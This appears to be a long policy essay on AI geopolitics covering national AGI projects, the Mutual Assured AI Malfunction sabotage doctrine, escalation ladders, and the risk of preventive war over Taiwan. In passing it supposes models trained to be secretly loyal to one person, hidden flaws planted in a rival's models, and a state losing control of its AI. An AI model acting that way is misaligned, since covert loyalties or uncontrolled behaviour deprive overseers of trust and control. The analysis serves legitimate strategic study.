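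Aschenbrenner's comparison to nuclear weapons is less reassuring than he makes it sound. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. The heads of AI companies have similar personal power over whether to release a model, and moving that decision to the White House could just replace one person with another. Companies also release AI models for millions of people to use, for good or ill, while nuclear weapons stay under guard.

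Forethought considers the risk of concentrated power the strongest reason against a single project, and tentatively guesses that centralising would do more harm than good. Experts at rival companies could notice if someone had trained a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and the companies compete to sell good AI to everyone else. Fewer outsiders could check a single project, and it would have less reason to share its AI. Congress could write rules to make up for this, but a project with overwhelming power might ignore them.

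Forethought also disputes Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable. It argues that rising costs will reduce the number of competitors, but not necessarily to one, and that officials can protect national security through ordinary defence contracts. They could also stop a leader from pulling too far ahead by requiring it to sell to its competitors models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best. Part of the dispute is about definitions, because Aschenbrenner would count a set of defence contracts as a form of The Project. That broad definition makes his prediction more likely to come true, but many of the benefits he expects, such as a single chain of command, require a single government project.

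People who expect centralisation anyway have begun to design safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to block the training of new models. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people managing the risks did not also assess them. Harris and Harris want overseers to talk directly to researchers, because some companies use their policy staff to filter what officials hear. If a model became very persuasive, no team member would be allowed to question it alone. Oversight takes time, however, and these proposals do not resolve its conflict with the need to move quickly in a race.

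### What Washington has done

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the commission to advise it and does not have to follow its recommendations. Around the same time, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, called for AGI "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. Within months, Schmidt was arguing in print against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

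Funding is one reason the Manhattan Project is a poor parallel for a government takeover of AI companies. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts the project's peak annual cost at 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion today. Companies had promised to invest roughly that much each year in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. The bomb needed government money because it had no customers. AI companies can raise such sums themselves, so the case for a takeover has to rest on security and control.

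Harris and Harris found that security falls far short of what a national project would need. They write that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, though they redacted much of their evidence. The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70 percent of the small chips that monitor servers, and anyone who tampered with those chips would have a way into the servers. Moving these supply chains to the United States would take years, so a government that waited for political consensus would have to start its project with parts it couldn't trust.

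US officials have compared their AI plans to the Manhattan Project, but they have done much less than the comparison suggests. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission is meant to link the national laboratories' computers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. It doesn't merge the AI companies or aim to build superintelligence.

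The national laboratories are buying large AI computers. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the largest of the new machines is Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, with 100,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip is as powerful as two and a half H100s, the government's best AI computer will still have less than a quarter of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

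The sharpest confrontation so far was over a contract, much as in *AI 2027*. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow unrestricted military use of its Claude models. ExoBrain's *The Pentagon goes to war with Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials set a deadline of 27 February and threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on a product, whereas the White House in *AI 2027* plans to give one company's data centres to another. Still, the episode shows that officials will threaten to use the Act when an AI company refuses their demands.

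The rest of Aschenbrenner's storyline had not happened by 21 May 2026. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found no merger of the laboratories, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies. Nor had the government used the Act to start a national project. Aschenbrenner's deadline runs to 2028, so it is too early to call him wrong. In September, Gibbons still described company heads as the people who decide when to release powerful models.

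By early November, people with little interest in beating China were also calling for a takeover. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't own. After readers took this for a proposal to rescue the industry, Ackerman responded in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) by urging the American left to expropriate the companies. Ackerman objects to the companies' growing ties with the security agencies, which Aschenbrenner wants to strengthen. Even if both camps supported public ownership, they would want very different projects, and Beijing would have to work out which one it was facing.

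## Sabotage of a rival's AI project and whether the threat keeps the peace

A government that fears a rival's AI project can try to sabotage it, whether a ministry or a company runs the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such attacks can keep the peace, a theory they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Most critics accept that states would have reason to attack, but doubt that the result would be as stable as nuclear deterrence.

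### From spying to open hostilities

Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, with each step more damaging and harder to deny than the last. The lowest step is spying to learn how far a rival has got. The next is covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run so that it turns out worse than it should. The victim may blame its own mistakes, so neither government has to react in public. If that fails, the attacker can turn to open cyberattacks on data centres or the services they depend on. The next step is physical strikes on data centres, and the highest is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens targets unrelated to AI. They call an attack on a rival's AI project, at any level, a "maiming attack".

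Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), adds some grimmer steps, including the assassination of leading researchers and, at the top, nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics across the continent. Delaney thinks China would be much less likely to use the higher steps than the lower ones.

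Escalating slowly gives the target a chance to back down. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that it also lets the attacker find out whether a mild attack is enough. David Abecassis wrote the essay and speaks only for himself. Shulman worked at MIRI when it was called the Singularity Institute.

Theft may also belong on the ladder. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, suggests that stealing a model's weights is arguably a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. By that definition, China's theft of OpenBrain's model weights in *AI 2027* counts as a maiming attack, even though it damages nothing.

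### What the authors think already exists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer MAIM both as a description of the world and as a policy. The description depends on states having the motive and the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. The three argue that states have a motive because they can't rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. A rival strong enough to dominate everyone could break the promise without consequences, and if it lost control of its AI instead, everyone would be in danger. States have the means because the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, and foreign governments could block their supplies for months or years.

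Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics at length in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The reply appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine edited by Hendrycks and funded by the Center for AI Safety, where Khoja is a researcher. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the lower steps, spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks against them, need no new doctrine because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already do both routinely. Harris and Harris's unredacted report on the weaknesses of American AI datacenters circulated inside the Trump White House, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

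MIRI asks why, if MAIM already describes the world, nobody has seen threats or sabotage intended to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. Perhaps no project has come close enough to superintelligence, or perhaps the sabotage is covert and working. Both explanations make the description hard to test before a crisis. The evidence so far supports the claim that large AI projects are vulnerable to hostile states, but it doesn't show that this vulnerability influences what governments decide.

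### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither gains by going first. Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), list seven features that make this deterrence work. A nuclear launch crosses an unmistakable line, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and the victim's own weapons will survive and reach the attacker. Warheads don't launch on their own, and both sides understand the situation. Wildeford and Delaney find that AI lacks or may lack each of these features.

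Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this is the wrong test. MAD deters an attack by threatening revenge, whereas MAIM deters a project by threatening to disable it before it succeeds. Disabling a project doesn't require a surviving arsenal, and the damage is the same whether or not the victim learns who caused it. They also set a lower standard for success than nuclear deterrence, which has had to last for generations. MAIM would have to hold for only some years, until states could check on each other's AI work by agreed methods.

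Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a government that is unsure what is happening can usually wait, because it can still retaliate later. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) differs in a troubling way, because a government that waits may lose its only chance to act. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, similarly argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike.

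Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force as their precedent. It shows that a powerful state will sabotage a technology it fears. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, as the United States and China both could.

### Measures to keep the threat stable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states would have to work to keep MAIM stable. They want the powers to tell each other what they would attack and in what order, so that a limited attack doesn't look like the start of a war. They want data centres built far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also want enough transparency for a state to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots, at first through spying and later through inspections, which AI might help carry out.

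Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because a project that nobody can watch or disrupt looks like a bid for dominance. Delaney argues that a government that preferred MAIM to a race should therefore not aim for the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to keep out the most capable states. Level 4 also covers defence against states, and level 3 covers criminal gangs and disloyal employees. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) splits the scale to rate the protection of model weights separately from that of research secrets.

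A government could in principle keep criminals and terrorists out while leaving a rival state able to look in, but few officials would want to defend that choice in public after a theft. American advice is also moving towards stronger defences. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists power disruption, physical attack and cyberattack as the most acute threats to AI data centres, and recommends spending another $2 billion on cyber and physical defences by 2030.

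### Sabotage in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation for the theft of Agent-2. They do no serious damage because DeepCent's Centralized Development Zone has cut itself off from outside networks. Later attacks slow China by 40 percent, so work that would have taken a year takes 20 months. Meanwhile, the Pentagon drafts plans for physical strikes on Chinese data centres.

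The sequence resembles the ladder, but fear of sabotage doesn't lead either government to give up its project. The American attacks widen the US lead without ending the contest. The story also illustrates Hendrycks and Khoja's objection to hardened projects. China's zone is difficult to hack, which gives the Pentagon a reason to plan for a missile strike, a higher step on the ladder. The zone is an obvious target for missiles because it holds a large share of the country's chips at one fixed site.

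In reality, China would be harder to disable this way, because its chips are spread out and it would lose little of its compute even if it lost Horinger.

### When a strike would pay

A simple inequality helps to separate the objections to MAIM. Suppose a state has to decide whether to strike a rival's AI project now or never. It strikes if

(chance the strike works) × (chance the rival would win) × (loss if it does) > (cost of striking) + (chance of war) × (cost of war)

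The left side is the harm that the state expects to prevent, and the right side is what it expects to pay. Take some invented numbers. The strike works 90 percent of the time, and domination by the rival would be a loss of 100. Striking costs 5, and it carries a 20 percent chance of a war that would cost 150. The right side is then

5 + 0.2 × 150 = 35

If the rival has a 50 percent chance of winning, the left side is 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45, and the state strikes. If the rival's chance is 20 percent, the left side is 18, and the state holds back. The left and right sides are equal when the rival's chance is about 39 percent.

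| Assumptions | The state strikes if the rival's chance of winning is above |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 39% |
| The strike works only half the time | 70% |
| The chance of war is 40%, not 20% | 72% |
| Both of these changes | It never strikes |
| The loss is 200, not 100 | 19% |

The inequality also shows why a state would try something milder first. Suppose that stealing the rival's model prevents its victory half the time, causes a direct loss of 1 and carries only a 2 percent chance of war. When the rival's chance of winning is 50 percent, theft prevents an expected loss of 25 and causes an expected loss of 4, a net gain of 21. The strike gains only 10, so with these numbers China does better to steal Agent-2 than to bomb OpenBrain.

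Each of the main objections concerns a particular term, though real leaders don't calculate like this and nobody knows the true numbers. If a rival's projects are hard to observe, a state can't estimate the chance that the rival will win. Vague red lines leave the rival unsure where the threshold lies. A strike is less likely to work if the software can survive it, and retaliation raises the chance of war.

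### Seeing how close the rival is

Governments can count a rival's chips and photograph its data centres, but neither reliably shows how close a project is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which came partly from better algorithms and surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts, too quickly for spies to report it, and they may have a dozen laboratories to watch. The rival cannot tell an agent sent to measure its progress from one sent to steal its work. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information understating its progress.

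In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence. In the opposite case, the United States overlooks a new kind of model until it is too late to act. Because missing a real threat could be fatal, a frightened government might decide to risk acting on a false alarm.

The invented numbers show how much harm the uncertainty could do. Suppose a state thinks the rival's chance of winning is equally likely to be 20 percent or 60 percent. The average is 40 percent, just above the threshold for striking, so the state strikes for an expected net gain of 1 (36 against 35), despite a 50 percent chance that it has no good reason to. If it could learn the true figure first, it would strike only if that figure were 60 percent. The expected net gain would rise to 9.5, and the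 probability of a strike would fall by half.

MIRI argues that the way MAIM is supposed to produce transparency is circular. States are meant to obtain inspections by threatening attacks, but to make those threats believable they need a limit they can monitor, which requires inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening assets that have no clear connection to dangerous AI, but that is closer to blackmail.

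Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but argue that MAIM is not to blame, because states racing towards superintelligence would have the same fears without it. They think spying can support crude deterrence, and that fear of what might happen next gives both sides a motive to improve on it.

The reply works if both governments already regard superintelligence as a threat to their survival. There is little sign that Beijing does, and if it doesn't, a doctrine under which each side watches for the moment to attack could create some of the danger it is meant to manage. Watching is also difficult. Even METR, with a team inside Anthropic and the company's cooperation, could estimate the acceleration there only within a wide range, and a foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement from outside.

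### Where the red line lies

Hendrycks and his co-authors favour drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They distinguish this from present research, in which AI assists people. Under their proposal, a state that set thousands of AIs to design their successors would risk sabotage by its rivals.

MIRI objects that this line falls at about the last moment when anyone could react. The line is also blurred. A model that is good at programming is good at much of AI research, whatever its makers intended, and developers can add abilities after training ends. A state could therefore move towards full automation in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. The gradual speed-up at Anthropic looks much like this, because AI took over more of the work month by month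 and there was no single day when a rival could have said that the recursion had begun.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which is enough time to intervene. More fundamentally, they deny that deterrence needs precise limits. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour still restrain people, and American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, yet no rival has tested the threshold. If governments do misread each other, a rival can use a small early attack to signal that the victim has gone too far.

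Ambiguity has worked best as a deterrent where the forbidden act is plainly hostile, as shutting down another country's power grid would be. But AI companies train better models every month, and one that had crossed the line might sincerely believe it was just improving its product. The victim might then see early sabotage as unprovoked aggression.

MIRI would prefer a line drawn much earlier, around chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can see. But under the inequality, a strike isn't worthwhile early in a race, when the rival's chance of winning is low, so the threat of one is hard to believe. Later, the threat is more believable, but the state has less idea of when to act on it. A treaty could make an early line credible if breaking it were itself evidence of bad intentions.

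### Software that survives the attack

Bombs can destroy chips, but a company can keep copies of its model weights elsewhere and resume training from the last good version. MIRI doubts that any known form of sabotage would do more than delay a determined state. It cites the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips sit in many buildings under different owners, and operators could switch off the power once they noticed an attack. MIRI's essay also draws on tabletop exercises, including one based on *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects and slowed them down but did not stop them.

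The RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that, as Mazarr later summarised it, neither the US nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state might also reach superintelligence before the attack came and use its new AI to block it.

Defenders of MAIM point out that the most advanced computing is still highly concentrated, so an attacker only has to hit enough of the chips the leading project needs, rather than every chip in the country. Delaney adds that an attacker could claim to have planted hidden flaws in a rival's models. Even if the claim were false, the rival might stop trusting those models with weapons or military planning.

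Even a short delay could matter in these scenarios. With DeepCent only two months behind, a three-month setback to OpenBrain would put DeepCent ahead. But the US government would then have the same reason to attack DeepCent, and if both projects lost three months, OpenBrain would still lead by two. Mutual sabotage might give the world more time, but it would also give each government a new grievance every few weeks.

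Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage has to divert money and effort from research to defence. If rivals mainly threaten projects that use the most dangerous methods, developers may choose safer ones. And if a state ignores every warning and hardens its project anyway, its rivals learn that it is determined to dominate them. This is a much weaker claim than saying that no power would dare to try to build superintelligence. It presents MAIM as a way to slow a race and give warning, and a determined state might go ahead despite both.

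### Retaliation

The threat of retaliation could deter a country from attacking a rival's AI project, and Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem for MAIM's credibility. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the US government left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might fear nuclear war more than American domination, and a missile strike on American soil would be even riskier than a cyberattack. Washington could exploit that fear by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its data centres, while hardening them and concealing its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky but not obviously worse than MAIM without agreed limits.

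Hendrycks and Khoja do not directly answer this point, and one of their own examples counts against them. They cite the possibility of a nuclear response to a cyberattack as proof that vague red lines deter. If that possibility deters China from attacking vital American infrastructure, it may also deter China from sabotaging American data centres. With the invented numbers, a state that puts the chance of war above 57 percent never strikes, even if it is certain that the rival will win.

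Proponents of deterrence by sabotage argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that sabotage would then be self-defence. They expect opinion to change as officials grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Such a shift might make an attack easier to justify to allies and voters, but the country attacked would decide how to respond, and it would be unlikely to agree that it had started the conflict.

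The chance of war also discourages the rival from continuing its project, so it is hard to say whether a defender of MAIM should want that chance to be high or low. Rehman and colleagues argued that stopping an AI project is roughly as bad for a state as having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. It might as well continue and hope that the attack fails. The rival in the earlier example has a 50 percent chance of winning if left alone, and an attack that works 90 percent of the time cuts this to 5 percent. If winning is worth 100, continuing is still worth 5 before counting the cost of the project. But if the attack also brings a 20 percent chance of a war that would mean a loss of 150, the expected loss of 30 makes continuing worse than stopping.

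In this example, the danger of war is therefore a far stronger deterrent than the loss of the project. MIRI reaches the same conclusion using deterrence theory. MAIM starts as deterrence by denial, which threatens to make the plan fail. Because sabotage can't guarantee failure, MAIM has to rely on deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the plan itself and is more likely to escalate. The danger of war also restrains the state tempted to strike, so MAIM works only if the state tempted to race fears war more.

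A government that expects a vast reward will accept risks that would normally restrain it, and a large enough prize could outweigh even that danger. In the example, the racing state would press on if it valued winning at more than 600. Some critics go further and argue that racing always beats restraint, because superintelligence might bring limitless wealth and power, making the prize potentially infinite. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the other side's loss may be infinite too, and it would then have to strike at the slightest suspicion. Infinite payoffs also outweigh every other term, so the options can no longer be compared.

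Games provide some evidence of such risk-taking. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game in which teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the front-runner from deploying a radically powerful AI, and the game's developers said this concern had grown over time. Players don't have to live with the consequences of a war, so the games are better evidence that people think of this option than that a president would take it.

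### How likely the whole chain is

Delaney put rough probabilities on MAIM as a description of what will happen, with the United States in the lead:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence: 70 percent.
- If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months: 60 percent.
- If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war: 60 percent.

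Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, though the numbers are one analyst's judgement. The first two steps together have a probability of 42 percent. This leaves about a 17 percent chance that China seriously damages American AI development and the United States refuses to give way, which matters as much as the 25 percent to anyone worried about war.

The total also can't include cases where deterrence works perfectly. If Washington chose not to race because it expected an attack, China would have no reason to attack, and outsiders would see only a slower American programme.

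### Resilience or preparation for strikes

By 2026 RAND's strategists were offering an alternative. Mazarr wants the United States and China to commit formally not to attack each other's AI development, and to support the promise with better intelligence and continued investment. Above all, he wants a country to make itself resilient by dispersing, concealing and hardening its AI systems, protecting its infrastructure and keeping the ability to retaliate. In terms of the inequality, resilience lowers the chance that a strike works, while reassurance is meant to reduce the loss that each side expects if the other gets ahead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends a resilient AI ecosystem and defences against AI-enabled weapons. Its aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than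 to win the race or slow it down.

This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which works only if projects stay visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secret, heavily defended race would invite panic. Their concern is reasonable if one country might suddenly pull far ahead, because a rival that could no longer disrupt the project might consider attacking the country itself. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer such a war to certain defeat.

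Mazarr thinks that situation is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment offers total victory. He adds that neither government seems to be thinking in terms of a sudden decisive advantage. AI research measurably accelerated later in 2026, which makes his gradual path less certain, though the acceleration is still far smaller than in *AI 2027*. Which policy is safer depends heavily on how fast AI advances. Resilience suits a slow contest, in which a country that falls behind has time to recover, while MAIM was designed for a fast one.

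In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes argues that the United States should examine diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options for preventing China from reaching AGI first, including strikes on data centres before China has the technology. He wants agencies to work out now what intelligence would justify such strikes, and to weigh the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centres based on how China might one day use them.

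States have already begun to treat data centres as military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Those attacks came after fighting had started and hit neither side's homeland, so they are weak evidence that a nuclear power would open hostilities this way. They fit better with Delaney's point that Chinese strikes on American AI sites would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

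## Taiwan, preventive attack and the risk of open war

Besides limited missile strikes on data centres, the scenarios raise the prospect of open war, most often over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims and where the company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. *AI 2027* brings the two powers close to such a war several times but never depicts one. Whether that is believable depends on when a state that expects to be weaker later would choose to fight now. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, debated how AGI might affect that choice. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned their papers.

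### How close the stories come to war

In the story, China's leader commits the state to AGI in mid-2026, and Party members discuss extreme ways to cancel the West's advantage in chips, including a blockade or full invasion of Taiwan. After China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 and the United States responds with cyberattacks, both governments reposition forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. By August China is two months behind and expects the gap to grow. Doves in Beijing want to try harder to steal the weights, perhaps by breaking into a data centre. Hawks urge action against Taiwan, because TSMC still supplies more than 80 percent of American AI chips.

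The danger of war is greatest in the ending where OpenBrain slows down. In December 2027 China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss several kinds of agreement, but the two governments choose none, and Washington tightens its export controls. Two months later the American president decides to race for outright victory. He reasons that China may not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. In the other ending, China's leader realises that the United States could soon bring down his government. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but doesn't go to war when the president refuses.

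Aschenbrenner treats all-out war as the unlucky alternative to an all-out race. He expected AGI around 2027, when many Taiwan-watchers thought China would be ready to invade. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi Jinping had told his forces to be ready by that year, though this didn't mean Xi had decided to attack. Aschenbrenner compared the concentration of chipmaking on Taiwan to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry more about supply. They want chip factories outside Taiwan mainly because an invasion could end the West's lead in AI chips.

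### What China would gain by moving on Taiwan

A blockade would stop new chips from leaving the island but wouldn't affect those already running in American data centres, so it would work slowly. Suppose that American AI compute would normally double every year and that a blockade removes 80 percent of the new chips. If the blockade began in mid-2026, the United States would have about half the compute it would otherwise have had by December 2027, when OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in the racing ending. If it began in August 2027, when the hawks press their case, the loss by December would be only about 17 percent, which would do little to stop OpenBrain.

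China would also lose the Taiwanese chips it smuggles in. Capturing the factories wouldn't help much, because they need Dutch machines and foreign suppliers to keep running. A blockade might be more useful as a threat, since it would hurt the whole American economy and Beijing could offer to lift it in return for a pause.

The season could also delay an invasion. Ian Easton's *The Chinese Invasion Threat* (2017) names April and October as the best months for crossing the strait. A Chinese government that decided on war in December 2027 would have to cross in winter or wait until April 2028, when OpenBrain completes a superintelligence in the slowdown ending.

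### Why a declining state might fight

War is so costly that two governments should usually both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely outcome of fighting. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they may fail to reach one even if neither misjudges the other. When power is shifting quickly, the rising state can't commit to keeping today's terms once it is stronger.

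Suppose that China and the United States are in a dispute over something worth 100 to each of them. If they fight now, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and loses 15 in the fighting, so war is worth 35 to each. Any division that gives both of them more than 35 is better than war. But suppose American AI will cut China's chance of winning to 10 percent next year. Washington could then reopen the bargain and leave China with about 10. China therefore can't rely on an offer of 50 today, and it does better to fight. In general, the declining state fights if

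chance of winning now − chance of winning later > cost of war

where the cost is a percentage of what is at stake. Here the drop of 40 exceeds the cost of 15. If the war would probably turn nuclear and cost 60, China would accept its decline.

The argument about preventive attack depends on a large and fast shift in power, shrinking time to act, a military option that might work, and the lack of a credible guarantee from the side gaining power. The main texts meet these conditions to different degrees.

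| Condition | *Situational Awareness* | *Superintelligence Strategy* | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fast shift in power | Yes, decades of military technology in a few years | Yes, once AI does AI research by itself | Yes, within months | Yes, if nobody acts |
| Closing window | Yes | Yes | Yes, from August 2027 | The 2029 deal holds it open |
| Usable military option | Mentioned as a last-ditch attack | Yes, sabotage and strikes on data centres | Weak, because Taiwan works slowly | Each side can disable the other's chips |
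| No credible guarantee | Washington offers a promise it could break | Yes, hence the threat of sabotage | Yes, until the AIs make a deal | Inspections reduce the need for trust |

To reduce the danger of a desperate attack, Aschenbrenner proposed that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. On Fearon's argument, this is the worst time to make such a promise, because China could not enforce it. Mueller, a RAND strategist, thinks such inducements work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave. A state can also reassure a rival by staying vulnerable to punishment, but the winner of Aschenbrenner's race would no longer be vulnerable.

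### How often states have chosen preventive war

In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. That figure probably overstates the danger, because Allison chose prominent rivalries, the declining power did not start all of those wars, and neither of his two cases from after 1945 led to war. Fear of decline did matter in 1914, when German generals expected Russia to complete its rearmament by about 1917.

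Mueller cites Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation. Washington had cut off Japan's oil that summer, and Japan had less than two years' supply. Its leaders went to war against a far larger economy because they thought waiting would be worse. Export controls on chips resemble the oil cutoff, but China seemed less desperate for chips in 2026 than Japan had been for oil, since it was leaving hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips in Hong Kong.

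In closer parallels from the nuclear age, the stronger state held back. The United States didn't use its monopoly on the bomb to attack the Soviet Union, and President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950. Kennedy's officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and sounded out Moscow, but China tested its first bomb the next year. Soviet officials suggested a similar attack in 1969 but didn't carry it out. The preventive strikes that did happen, on Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, were against countries without nuclear weapons.

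Leaders have good reasons to hesitate before starting a preventive war. The losses begin immediately, while the danger the war is meant to prevent may never arrive. Intelligence reports may be wrong, and allies will probably see the attacker as the aggressor. Mueller observes that leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. He adds that major wars still happen, often because clever leaders with fairly good information make bad decisions.

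### Which side is more likely to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three ways a race to AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but thought a state more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

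This reverses the usual roles, since China is the desperate attacker in most of the stories. A country that already had AGI might expect its attack to succeed, whereas one that was behind would be attacking from weakness. *AI 2027* hints at this when the Pentagon draws up strike plans while America is ahead. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which is evidence against the finding, although it had few bombs in those years and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe.

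China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and put them to use faster. Beijing's emphasis on spreading AI through the economy fits this strategy better than a plan for war. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company.

### Whether nuclear weapons remove the motive

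Fearon denies that AGI would bring the kind of shift in power that makes preventive war worthwhile, because a country that can destroy even a few of an attacker's cities is too dangerous to invade, however weak it is otherwise. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and 7 percent of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

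He also thinks a threatened country would find ways around any defence. It could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities or hide weapons on the seabed. A colleague suggested to him that China could put its missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies. In the inequality above, nuclear weapons limit how far China's position can fall and greatly raise the cost of war.

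Fearon is less reassuring about Taiwan. AI-guided targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island, and Chinese missiles already threaten American bases in the western Pacific. He expects better targeting to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves by moving. Both sides might also lose confidence in complicated operations if each suspected that the other had hacked its systems. But a nuclear auction is most dangerous over places that both sides care about intensely, and he names Taiwan as one of them.

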